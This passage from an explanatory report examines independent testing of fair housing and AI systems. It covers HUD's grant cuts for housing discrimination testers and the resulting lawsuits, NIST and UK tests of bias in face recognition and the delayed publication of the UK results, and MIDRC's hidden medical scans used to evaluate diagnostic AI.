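Four groups sued, and on 26 March a judge ordered HUD to restore the grants. A letter to HUD from the Office of Rep. Simon (2026), signed by dozens of members of Congress, describes this as a court blocking the department. But the judge withdrew the order on 14 April, after the Supreme Court ruled in a similar case that such claims probably belong in the court that hears contract disputes with the government. The groups dropped the case in December without a ruling on whether the cancellations were legal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. Department of Housing and Urban Development*).

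Meanwhile, HUD had stopped awarding new grants. Groups had applied by November 2024 for money that would expire on 30 September 2025, and by late July HUD had awarded none of it. HUD admitted that it had paused grantmaking for the first time in the programme's 30-year history, but said it would meet the deadline. Sooknanan (2025), the judge in that case, found in her *Memorandum Opinion* that there did not seem to be enough time left, and ordered HUD to produce a plan. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then issued an injunction in August. HUD made the awards on the last day. It may have intended to do so all along, but the delay had already led the Tennessee Fair Housing Council to stop all its testing, including an ongoing investigation of discriminatory advertising.

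Groups can take months to recover after their funding returns. *Trump's War on Fair Housing* (Covert, 2026) describes an Arizona group that laid off four of its eight staff when its grant ran out in June 2025. It won new grants in April 2026 and hired three people, only one of whom had worked there before. By late August, it had still not returned to its previous level of work.

Even a three-year grant offers limited protection, because HUD and the grantee must sign a new agreement every year. In July 2026, more than twenty groups partway through such grants were waiting for their next year's money.

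### The July 2026 notices

On 2 July 2026, HUD announced how it would spend the $56 million from the 2025 budget. The department offered about $46 million in roughly five large awards and $10 million to state and local agencies. For the first time, it set aside nothing for enforcement grants or public education.

The five awards were meant for building up organisations, and by law such an award may not exceed half of the recipient's yearly budget. The groups calculated that the smallest award would be $5 million over two years, or $2.5 million a year, so a recipient would need a yearly budget of at least $5 million. Most fair housing groups have budgets between $400,000 and $2 million. HUD also gave extra points to law schools and first-time applicants, and the largest award, $25 million, was to go to a university with a law school, according to the groups.

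HUD called this modernisation. It argued that the old process had become formulaic and less competitive, and that some funded activities had no basis in the law. It also cited a backlog of investigations and new forms of discrimination that are harder to detect. HUD had given extra points before, in 2022, for work on climate change. Scott Turner, the housing secretary, told a Senate subcommittee in May that fair housing "is about equal rights, not extra rights", as Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

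HUD has a point about competition. In their own complaint, the groups describe enforcement grants as "akin to an entitlement program", with many of the same recipients every year. They reply that investigations take years and need continuity, and that HUD had rated most of them highly enough to apply again. But making only five awards was an odd way to increase competition, if that was HUD's aim.

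The notices would also have given HUD more control over the work. HUD planned to make the large awards as cooperative agreements, under which it could approve the work plan and everything the recipient produced. It named discrimination by state and local governments as a special focus of the largest award. It has separately announced a rule to "define the scope of testing" under the enforcement grants. If the government picks a tester's targets and approves its results, the tester is independent of landlords but not of the government. This would matter just as much to a group testing AI systems that a government uses or wants to promote.

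### The order of August 2026 and its aftermath

The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance sued on 23 July. The Massachusetts group expected to lay off half of its eight staff. A newer group in Memphis, which the Alliance founded under an earlier HUD grant, began to discuss closing.

On 26 August a federal judge ruled for the groups in Joun's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026). He found that HUD had failed to properly explain the changes when it made them or to consider how far the groups relied on the money. He also called HUD's reasons pretextual, because five awards could not broaden participation. He cancelled the notices for the 2025 money and ordered HUD to distribute that money as it had the year before. He did not hold that HUD must fund any particular group or keep the old system permanently. Over 100 organisations had historically received the funding,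 according to Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups* (2026).

This was a temporary restraining order, granted because the judge thought the groups were likely to win. HUD told Smart Cities Dive that its notices were lawful and that it would use "all legal options". The members of Congress wrote on 1 September that they knew of no step HUD had taken to comply, and asked for its plan by 9 September. The money was due to expire at the end of that month. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reports that on 30 September another judge suspended the same deadline for nearly $56 million in grants for housing counselling, a separate HUD programme.

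The administration requested no money for the testers' programme in 2026, but Congress provided $56 million, with at least $40.5 million reserved for enforcement grants. The White House budget office then did not release the 2026 money to HUD until late July. Funding from fees would not depend on the yearly budget, though someone would still have to decide who receives it.

Joun's order does not cover HUD's notices for the 2026 money. HUD offered about $13.6 million of that money for about thirteen new enforcement grants, to begin in July 2027, and reserved the rest of the enforcement money for existing grants. Groups that won enforcement grants from the 2023 or 2024 budgets cannot apply for the new ones, even though most of the 2023 grants will have ended by July 2027.

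## Government tests of face recognition in the United States and Britain

Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so a tester with enough labelled photographs can count face recognition software's errors directly, without the matched pairs of people that a housing test needs. The United States government runs an ongoing test of this kind and publishes the results. The British government commissioned a test of the software its police use, but published the results more than a year after police chiefs learned of them.

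### NIST's standing test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, accepts face recognition algorithms from developers and runs them on photographs that government agencies collected in their ordinary work. Developers never see the photographs. NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates but does not set a pass mark or certify algorithms. A separate programme that began in 2026 covers other kinds of AI model.

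NIST has its own copy of each algorithm, so a developer cannot change it during a test. But the developer decides what to submit, and NIST does not test finished commercial products, so an algorithm that does well may be a prototype that nobody can buy.

### How the software decides on a match

Face recognition software reduces each face to a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score reaches it.

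In one-to-one matching, the software compares two photographs, for instance to unlock a phone. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph, the probe, with a database of known faces, the gallery. Testers measure two error rates for searches:

false positive identification rate = searches that return a wrong candidate ÷ all searches for people who are not in the gallery

false negative identification rate = searches that do not return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the gallery

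In both cases, a candidate counts only if its score reaches the threshold. In an invented example, a tester searches for 1,000 people who are not in the gallery and the software returns somebody for 20 of them, a false positive rate of 2%. The tester then searches for 1,000 people who are in the gallery and the software misses 50, a false negative rate of 5%. A higher threshold would reduce the false positive rate and increase the false negative rate.

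Which error matters more depends on the use. After a false negative, the owner of a locked phone has to try again, while a false positive in a shop can get an innocent customer thrown out. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives the example of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false positives. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned the chain from using such systems for five years.

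Nearly all systems apply the same threshold to everyone, which leads to differences between groups. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to photos of two different East Asian women than to photos of two different Polish women, it will wrongly match the East Asian women more often. Testers will miss this difference if they set a separate threshold for each group to make the false positive rates equal, and many academic studies had done something similar.

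An investigator can also set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns, say, the 50 most similar faces. The false positive rate is then 100% for every group, and a correct identification depends on the person who looks through those faces.

### Gender Shades and the 2019 report

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial software for classifying faces as male or female was least accurate on darker-skinned women. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted NIST to start measuring demographic differentials. It was probably one of several reasons, since NIST's subsequent report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), also cites earlier studies of face recognition itself and a Georgetown University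 report on its use by police.

Critics had widely cited poor results in gender classification as evidence that face recognition also performed poorly, and Grother and his colleagues objected to this. A gender classifier sorts a single photograph into one of two categories it learned in training, while a face recognition algorithm compares photographs of people who were usually not in its training data. Poor results in gender classification therefore do not establish poor results in face recognition.

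So NIST measured the second task by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. These were police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. None came from social media or video surveillance.

Grother and colleagues found that the error rates of most of the algorithms differed between demographic groups. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. In American mugshots,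 American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, reversing part of this pattern. Patrick Grother, the lead author, called such results an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, although the study did not examine causes.

False negatives depended more on photography. Black Americans had some of the lowest rates in mugshots, which police take with standard lighting, but people from Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates in the hurried photographs from border crossings. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that a camera can underexpose dark skin, or catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. Better photography can fix these problems, but it does much less to reduce false positives, which occur even in excellent photographs because the algorithm rates two different people as similar.

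NIST tested one-to-many searches for demographic effects on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false positive rates for Black women. Critics who cited *Gender Shades* against face recognition had relied on the wrong kind of evidence, but they were right that many systems worked less well for Black women. Some of the most accurate search algorithms, however, had no detectable demographic difference in false positives, so a buyer could avoid most of the problem by choosing carefully.

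### The current test of searches

NIST's current test of demographic effects in searches uses a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 adults. NIST searches this gallery with 858,098 photographs from applications, which are of much better quality. Some of the people in the application photographs are also in the gallery and some are not, so NIST can measure the rates of both missed matches and false matches.

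NIST divides people into eight groups, by sex and by four regions of birth: Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. It has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as France, Britain and the United States. This approach is reasonable for a border agency but less useful to an American police force, because the groups include nobody born in the United States. The groups are also broad. NIST combines Nigeria, which itself has many peoples, with Ghana, Senegal and several other countries. Age also affects the results, but this test does not account for it.

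The gaps in false positive rates between demographic groups vary widely by algorithm. With one algorithm in NIST's explanation, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of any such gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. Most false matches are with someone from the same group, so an East Asian woman in a probe photograph has about 3.4 times as many chances to match the wrong person as an Eastern European woman. A rough adjustment for this leaves about a 60-fold difference attributable to the first algorithm. The second algorithm's threefold gap may come entirely from the gallery, in which case the algorithm treats the groups about equally.

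The makeup of the gallery can also understate a difference. NIST highlights a 19-fold gap in false positive rates between West African and Eastern European women, but the gallery has only 10,675 West African women. With equal numbers of each, the gap would have been nearer 50-fold. NIST therefore warns that its false positive table is good for comparing algorithms on this gallery but does not predict rates on others.

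### Britain tests the software its police use

Grother and colleagues had advised anyone who operates face recognition to test their own algorithm on their own images, perhaps with the help of a specialist laboratory, and the British government followed about half of this advice.

British police can search about 19 million photographs of people in custody, held in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, usually after a crime, with a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell. They use Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan software. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the department, which is responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned an independent test in winter 2023 while also working to increase the number of searches. It chose the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to run the test.

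The laboratory tested version 5.5, which police were using, on photographs of 401 volunteers rather than on police evidence. The volunteers were actors, film extras and teenage police cadets. Some of the photographs were custody-style portraits and others were snapshots or selfies, but the quality was generally good. The gallery was about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally between men and women and between white, Black and Asian people.

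With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared in another 3,914 searches, for people who were not in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the following results.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong candidate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
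|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, so nearly all the false positives for Black people involved women. People in their twenties had a rate of 5.2%, against 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

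At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13.1% of Black people who were in the gallery, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people. A miss usually helps the person in the photograph, who escapes further investigation, and hurts the victim of the crime.

Error rates in real police searches at the same threshold are probably higher than these percentages for everyone, because the police database has about a hundred times as many images as the test gallery and so more chances for a false match. The gap between white and Black people is probably narrower, because the database also has a different mix of people. If that mix resembles the arrest figures that the laboratory quotes, the database contains roughly 30 times as many images of Black people as the test gallery and 260 times as many of white people.

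A false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, and who may become a suspect in a stranger's crime. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of these people, assuming that the photographs police searched for had the same ethnic and sex mix as arrests. White people made up 82% of arrests but would make up 43% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates.

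### Reducing the gap to one number

NIST tests so many algorithms that it also publishes summary measures, which an international standard of 2024 requires. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Another is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For n groups with error rates r₁ to rₙ:

worst rate over geometric mean = max(r₁, …, rₙ) / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

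Dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates gives 1 if every group has the same rate. The British rates at a threshold of 0.80 are 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The product of these rates is 0.88, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is about 0.96%. The rate for Black people, the worst-treated group, was therefore about 5.7 times the geometric mean. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest gives a much larger figure, almost 140.

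Both figures depend heavily on the 0.04% rate. Its standard error is as large as the rate, which suggests that it comes from a single false match among 168 white volunteers. A second false match would have doubled the rate, halved the ratio of highest to lowest, and reduced the summary measure from 5.7 to 4.6. With no false matches, the geometric mean would have been zero and the measure undefined. White people clearly had far fewer false positives, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

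The measure can also improve while the system gets worse. At a threshold of 0.70, the measure falls to 1.7 because the rate for white people has risen faster than the others, yet more than half of searches for Black people return a wrong candidate. A buyer who compared systems by this measure alone could choose the one that made the most mistakes.

### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now returned "results of limited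 benefit", and the council reversed the order the following month.

The forces had reason to complain, since three quarters of the searches that used to produce a lead no longer did. The loss was much smaller in the laboratory's test, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of searches that found the right person from 99.0% to 91.9%. The most likely explanation is image quality. A blurred face from a security camera gets a lower score than a selfie even when the match is correct, so a high threshold removes many more true matches in police work than in the laboratory.

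But some of the lost leads were false, and Wilding and Boffey do not report how many, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold mainly let offenders escape or mainly spared innocent people and saved officers' time. The police could have estimated the proportion of false leads by rerunning old searches at the higher threshold, using cases in which an investigation had confirmed the suspect's identity.

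The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the threshold now in use. The Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the rate was only 97.4%. The differences between groups were statistically significant at those lower thresholds. The Home Office nevertheless said the software was more likely to incorrectly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

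### Publication in December 2025

The Home Office published the laboratory's report, dated October 2025, on 4 December, the day it opened a public consultation on police use of face recognition. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

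The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said more bluntly that the lack of any known harm in an individual case was "more by luck than design" (Quinn, *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*). Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and those questioned may never learn that software suggested their name.

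Cognitec responded that the police were using an old version. Version 5.9 was current, and a company manager told Biometric Update that the upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The 2025 report does not test that claim, but it illustrates why a good score for a company's latest algorithm, at NIST or elsewhere, may reveal little about the one a police force is using.

### The case for human review

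The Home Office and the police argue that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces it returns with the original picture. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence. Police may treat the result as intelligence to follow up, but not as proof. The Home Office says that these safeguards were in place before the test and that the police reissued their training and guidance after it.

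On this view, a low threshold is sensible because a wrong candidate wastes a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas a missed match may leave a rapist or murderer free. The searches can also help to identify missing people and the dead. NIST treats investigation as a case where human reviewers, rather than a strict threshold, should sort the candidates.

The argument depends on how well people compare faces, which the National Physical Laboratory did not test. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at it, that their ability varies widely, and that their accuracy depends partly on the race and sex of both the viewer and the person in the photograph. Searching millions of faces makes the task harder, because the search returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and an operator is most likely to accept these by mistake.

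Even good reviewers would not necessarily close the gap between groups. If they rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates of every ethnicity, the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 5.5% to 0.55% for Black people and from 0.04% to 0.004% for white people. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the two rates would be the same. To remove the difference, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting wrong candidates from the groups that the software returns too often.

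The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to look into the matter, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases relying heavily on the results led to inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

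The Home Office had argued that human review made a known bias in the software tolerable. Review would have to work nearly every time to do that, and the inspectors found that it failed too often, though only in a minority of cases. It may still be useful despite these failures.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office had already chosen a new algorithm, made by Idemia, through an open competition that considered bidders' performance in the Home Office's own tests. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the algorithm with the same volunteers. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between the two gave no misses or false positives, and so no differences between groups.

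The result is impressive, but police are unlikely to reproduce it exactly. Poor pictures lower the scores of correct matches, and a gallery a hundred times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which raises the highest wrong score. The scores of correct and wrong matches may then overlap, in which case police will again have to choose between missing suspects and returning innocent people as matches.

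A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", which is true only at some settings. At a threshold of 2,010, people under 42 had significantly more false positives than older people. The false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but with so few volunteers the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a government could make that result more likely by recruiting fewer people, although nothing suggests that this happened here.

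The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test is more cautious than the department's spokesperson was, and says only that there are settings without significant variation. It says the department will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor the system in use. But it also says the police may consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy", so the police chiefs' council could lower the threshold again if forces complain about too few leads.

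The new algorithm was due to undergo operational testing in early 2026 and be deployed later that year. In November, the inspectorate reported that the algorithm used for the searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### When the customer controls the results

The National Physical Laboratory was independent of Cognitec and Idemia, and there is no sign that anyone interfered with its measurements. It was less independent of the Home Office, which commissioned the test, bought the software under test, wanted police to use it more, and decided when to publish. The Home Office and the police chiefs also decided what to do about the results.

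Even before publication, the test led police chiefs to raise the threshold and allowed the Home Office to check the replacement against the same photographs. But the chiefs later reversed the increase, and no outsider knew enough to object. The ICO's complaint, the commissioners' criticism and the press investigation all came within days or weeks of publication.

Secrecy also affected people making decisions about the software. In 2025, before the report came out, the inspectorate that later criticised the searches urged forces to "fully exploit" them. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025), it wanted a rule that no force should close an investigation before checking its images against the database. If the bias had been public knowledge, inspectors might have given the same advice, but they would have had to address it.

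The government may have had good reasons to wait, since its testers needed time to finish the report and early figures can mislead. But these reasons do not explain why it did not tell the data protection regulator, which could have received the findings in confidence. An earlier test of NEC's software by the same laboratory had found settings without significant differences between groups. Those results came out in 2023, the year after the laboratory collected the photographs. Two tests are too few to show that the government publishes good news faster, but people will always have reason to suspect this when the client can choose the publication date.

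NIST has less of this problem because it publishes results routinely and does not run a police force. But it cannot make anyone act on those results, and an agency can still buy an algorithm after reading that it has a 200-fold gap. The British test was tied to an actual purchase and setting, so its findings had a more direct use.

A contract could combine the advantages of both by setting a publication date before the test starts and requiring that the regulator and the client receive the results at the same time. William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked for something close to this after the 2025 report, telling Wilding and Boffey that oversight requires "the timely publication of relevant research". In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent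 watchdog for police use of such technologies. If the watchdog received test results only when the Home Office chose to release them, it would be in the same position as the ICO was in 2024.

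## Hidden medical images for testing diagnostic AI

NIST can hide its test photographs from developers because government agencies already hold millions of photographs. Medical scans, however, are spread across thousands of hospitals and clinics, which rarely share them. Since August 2020, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) has been collecting scans from American hospitals with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). MIDRC gives most of the scans to researchers for developing AI and keeps about a fifth hidden for testing.

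Software that reads scans is already common. Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* counts 950 AI products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale, 723 of them for radiology. *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation*, from the non-profit research group NCHR, cites a 2025 analysis that found many cleared products had not been robustly tested across different hospitals and populations.

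### From the hospital to the collection

Two radiology societies and one medical physics society lead MIDRC, and the University of Chicago hosts it. Hospitals send scans through the radiology societies. By January 2023, 40 sites in 23 states were contributing, according to MIDRC (2023).

Hospitals remove names and other identifying details before a scan reaches MIDRC, but keep the time between a patient's scans and tests. A researcher can therefore pick out X-rays taken within two days of a positive COVID test without knowing the date of either.

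MIDRC then checks the quality of the images and makes the records consistent. One hospital may write "CXR portable" where another writes "chest, one view, bedside", so MIDRC gives both the same standard code. Its database rejects records that do not fit the common format, as MIDRC's *Sharable curated, diverse medical images at scale* explains.

### Splitting the scans

The simplest way to choose the hidden scans would be to give every patient the same 20% chance of selection. In this invented example, a hospital sends a large batch that includes these four groups.

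| Group | Patients in the batch | Hidden by a random split, about 95% of the time | Hidden by a stratified split |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women over 65 | 400 | 64 to 96 | 80 |
| Black men under 65 | 100 | 12 to 28 | 20 |
| Asian women over 65 | 40 | 3 to 13 | 8 |
| American Indian men under 65 | 5 | 0 to 3 | 1 |

Chance has little effect on how much of the largest group is in the hidden set. But about one in 13 random splits would put four or fewer of the Asian women in that set, and about one in three would put none of the American Indian men there.

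*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes the method MIDRC uses instead. If a patient already has scans in the collection, MIDRC first puts the new scans with the old ones. Without this step, a developer could train software on one scan of a patient and MIDRC could test it on another scan of the same person. MIDRC then groups the remaining patients who match on hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly picks about a fifth of each group to hide.

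Baughan and colleagues tried this split 2,000 times on 5,000 real patients, leaving out the hospital as a variable. The hidden fifth contained about 59 Asian patients on average, with a standard deviation of about four. With a simple random split, the standard deviation would be about seven.

 

The method did no better than chance for the 17 American Indian patients. There were 9,072 possible strata for 5,000 patients, so many strata held only one or two people, too few to take a fifth from. Stratified sampling prevents an unlucky split, but only more scans from hospitals that treat underrepresented patients can make up for a shortage of them.

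### How many sick patients a fairness test needs

A diagnostic system's sensitivity is the share of sick patients that it correctly flags. To compare sensitivity between two groups, a tester can use only the patients who really have the disease. If the groups have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ sick patients, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂)

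Suppose the software catches 90% of cases in one group and 80% in the other. With 50 sick patients in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 percentage points, so the tester cannot distinguish a ten-point gap from no gap. With 100 in each, the margin falls to just under ten points, but the measured gap would still be smaller than ten points in about half of tests, by chance. The tester therefore needs about 200 sick patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

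| True sensitivities | Sick patients per group for a 50% chance of detection | For an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 30 | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 100 | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 335 | about 680 |

If one patient in ten has the disease, 200 sick patients means 2,000 patients in each group.

By September 2023, MIDRC had hidden more than 29,000 imaging studies (MIDRC, 2023). At its average of roughly 2.4 studies per person, that is about 12,000 patients. If they resembled the 5,000 in Baughan and colleagues' trial, they included about 340 Asian and 20 American Indian patients with COVID. A tester could probably detect a ten-point gap for the Asian patients, but only a gap of around 30 points for the American Indian patients. These estimates are generous because any one test would use only scans of the right type.

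Researchers often leave out this kind of calculation. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all the papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in an image) from a major medical imaging conference in 2023 and found that they rarely accounted for variability in performance.

### From a request to a report

Before requesting a test from MIDRC, a developer finishes its software and specifies the medical task and patients it is for. MIDRC then advises on the test and draws a suitable sample from the hidden scans. For example, a test of software for adult chest X-rays would not include brain scans or scans of children.

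MIDRC runs the software on an isolated system in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to work on another computer. It then compares the software's answers with the correct ones and reports to the developer and the FDA. The developer receives only overall results, because results for each scan could help it tune the software to the hidden data.

Kinahan illustrates the process with a result of AUC = 0.82. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy patients score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

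Kinahan doesn't name the software or give the number of patients, so the 0.82 is probably an illustration. Its margin of error would be about 0.08 either way with 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, and about 0.03 with 500 of each.

AUC also does not account for the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. Two groups can have the same AUC while the software misses far more sick patients in one of them, if its scores for that group are lower overall. A fairness test therefore needs to measure the software's sensitivity for each group at the threshold hospitals will use.

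MIDRC chooses the scans and measures the AI's performance, so the developer cannot pick easy cases. But the developer decides whether to request a test, and the process Kinahan describes does not include a public report. A hospital choosing between two products would learn more from a table like NIST's.

### Nine algorithms and 814 X-rays

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 MIDRC competition in which teams built software to rate the severity of COVID on a chest X-ray from 0 to 24. The teams could train it on 2,079 public X-rays and any other data they had. They then submitted their software in containers, which the organisers ran on 814 X-rays that MIDRC had not yet released. These X-rays were separate from the ones MIDRC reserves for FDA applications.

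The severity of a lung infection is partly a matter of opinion, so three radiologists rated each test X-ray, and the organisers based the reference score, which served as the correct answer, on the median of their ratings. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that penalises large disagreements most. Kappa between the radiologists' sets of ratings was only 0.68 to 0.74.

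The best algorithm's agreement with the reference scores was 0.885, and the runner-up's was 0.875. Even with 814 patients, that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The winner's score does not show that it was better than a radiologist, because a median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them. When the organisers left out the X-rays that showed no lung damage, about a quarter of the total, the winner's score fell to 0.851. The mix of patients in a test can therefore affect a score more than the choice between the two best algorithms.

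The organisers matched the age, sex, race and ethnicity of the test patients to national figures for COVID cases. But they ranked the algorithms on a single score for all patients, which cannot show whether an algorithm performs worse for some groups than for others.

### Sending the software to the hospitals

*MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) describes why many hospitals will not share their scans. Stolen or misused data could harm patients and expose the hospital to lawsuits and fines. Someone also has to find, convert, anonymise and label the scans, then get legal approval to share them. The developer may get most of the profit while the hospital bears most of the risk.

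MedPerf instead uses federated evaluation, which sends the software to each hospital so that the scans can stay there. A group of experts first defines the medical task, how to prepare and label the data, and how to measure success. Each hospital prepares its own scans to these instructions. It then receives the software in a container with no network access, and a hospital administrator approves the run. The hospital checks the resulting figures and uploads only these figures, which MedPerf combines with those from the other hospitals.

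This could give testers access to scans that no central collection would receive. It can also help with small patient groups. Three hospitals with 70 sick Asian patients each could together provide the roughly 200 needed to detect a ten-point gap, if every hospital reports its results by group.

The tester gives up much control in return. It can't trace a strange result back to a scan and find that the label was wrong, as it could with a central collection, so it must trust each hospital's labels and preparation. Some measures are also hard to combine across hospitals. Adding up each hospital's hits and misses gives an exact overall sensitivity, but an exact overall AUC requires comparing sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at another.

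Hospitals' right to approve results protects patients, since a figure based on one or two people could reveal something about them. But it could also allow a hospital that helped develop the software, or has just bought it, to withhold an embarrassing result. A benchmark could reduce this risk by publishing how many hospitals ran the software and how many of them reported results.

### The plan for private assurance laboratories

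The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, wanted private laboratories to do this kind of testing across the United States. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Viewpoint assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands* that CHAI's leaders proposed the idea in a medical journal in December 2023 and called the laboratories a "shared resource". CHAI planned about 30 of them, some at member institutions such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic. Miliard reported in *CHAI* that the coalition worked with a national accreditation board to draft rules for certifying the laboratories, based on ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories.

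Google, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to CHAI, and a venture capital firm that invests in health start-ups argued that large companies would gain control over which products reached the market. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican member of Congress, saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture" in May 2024. Start-ups also had reason to worry about showing their software to a university hospital that might be developing a rival product.

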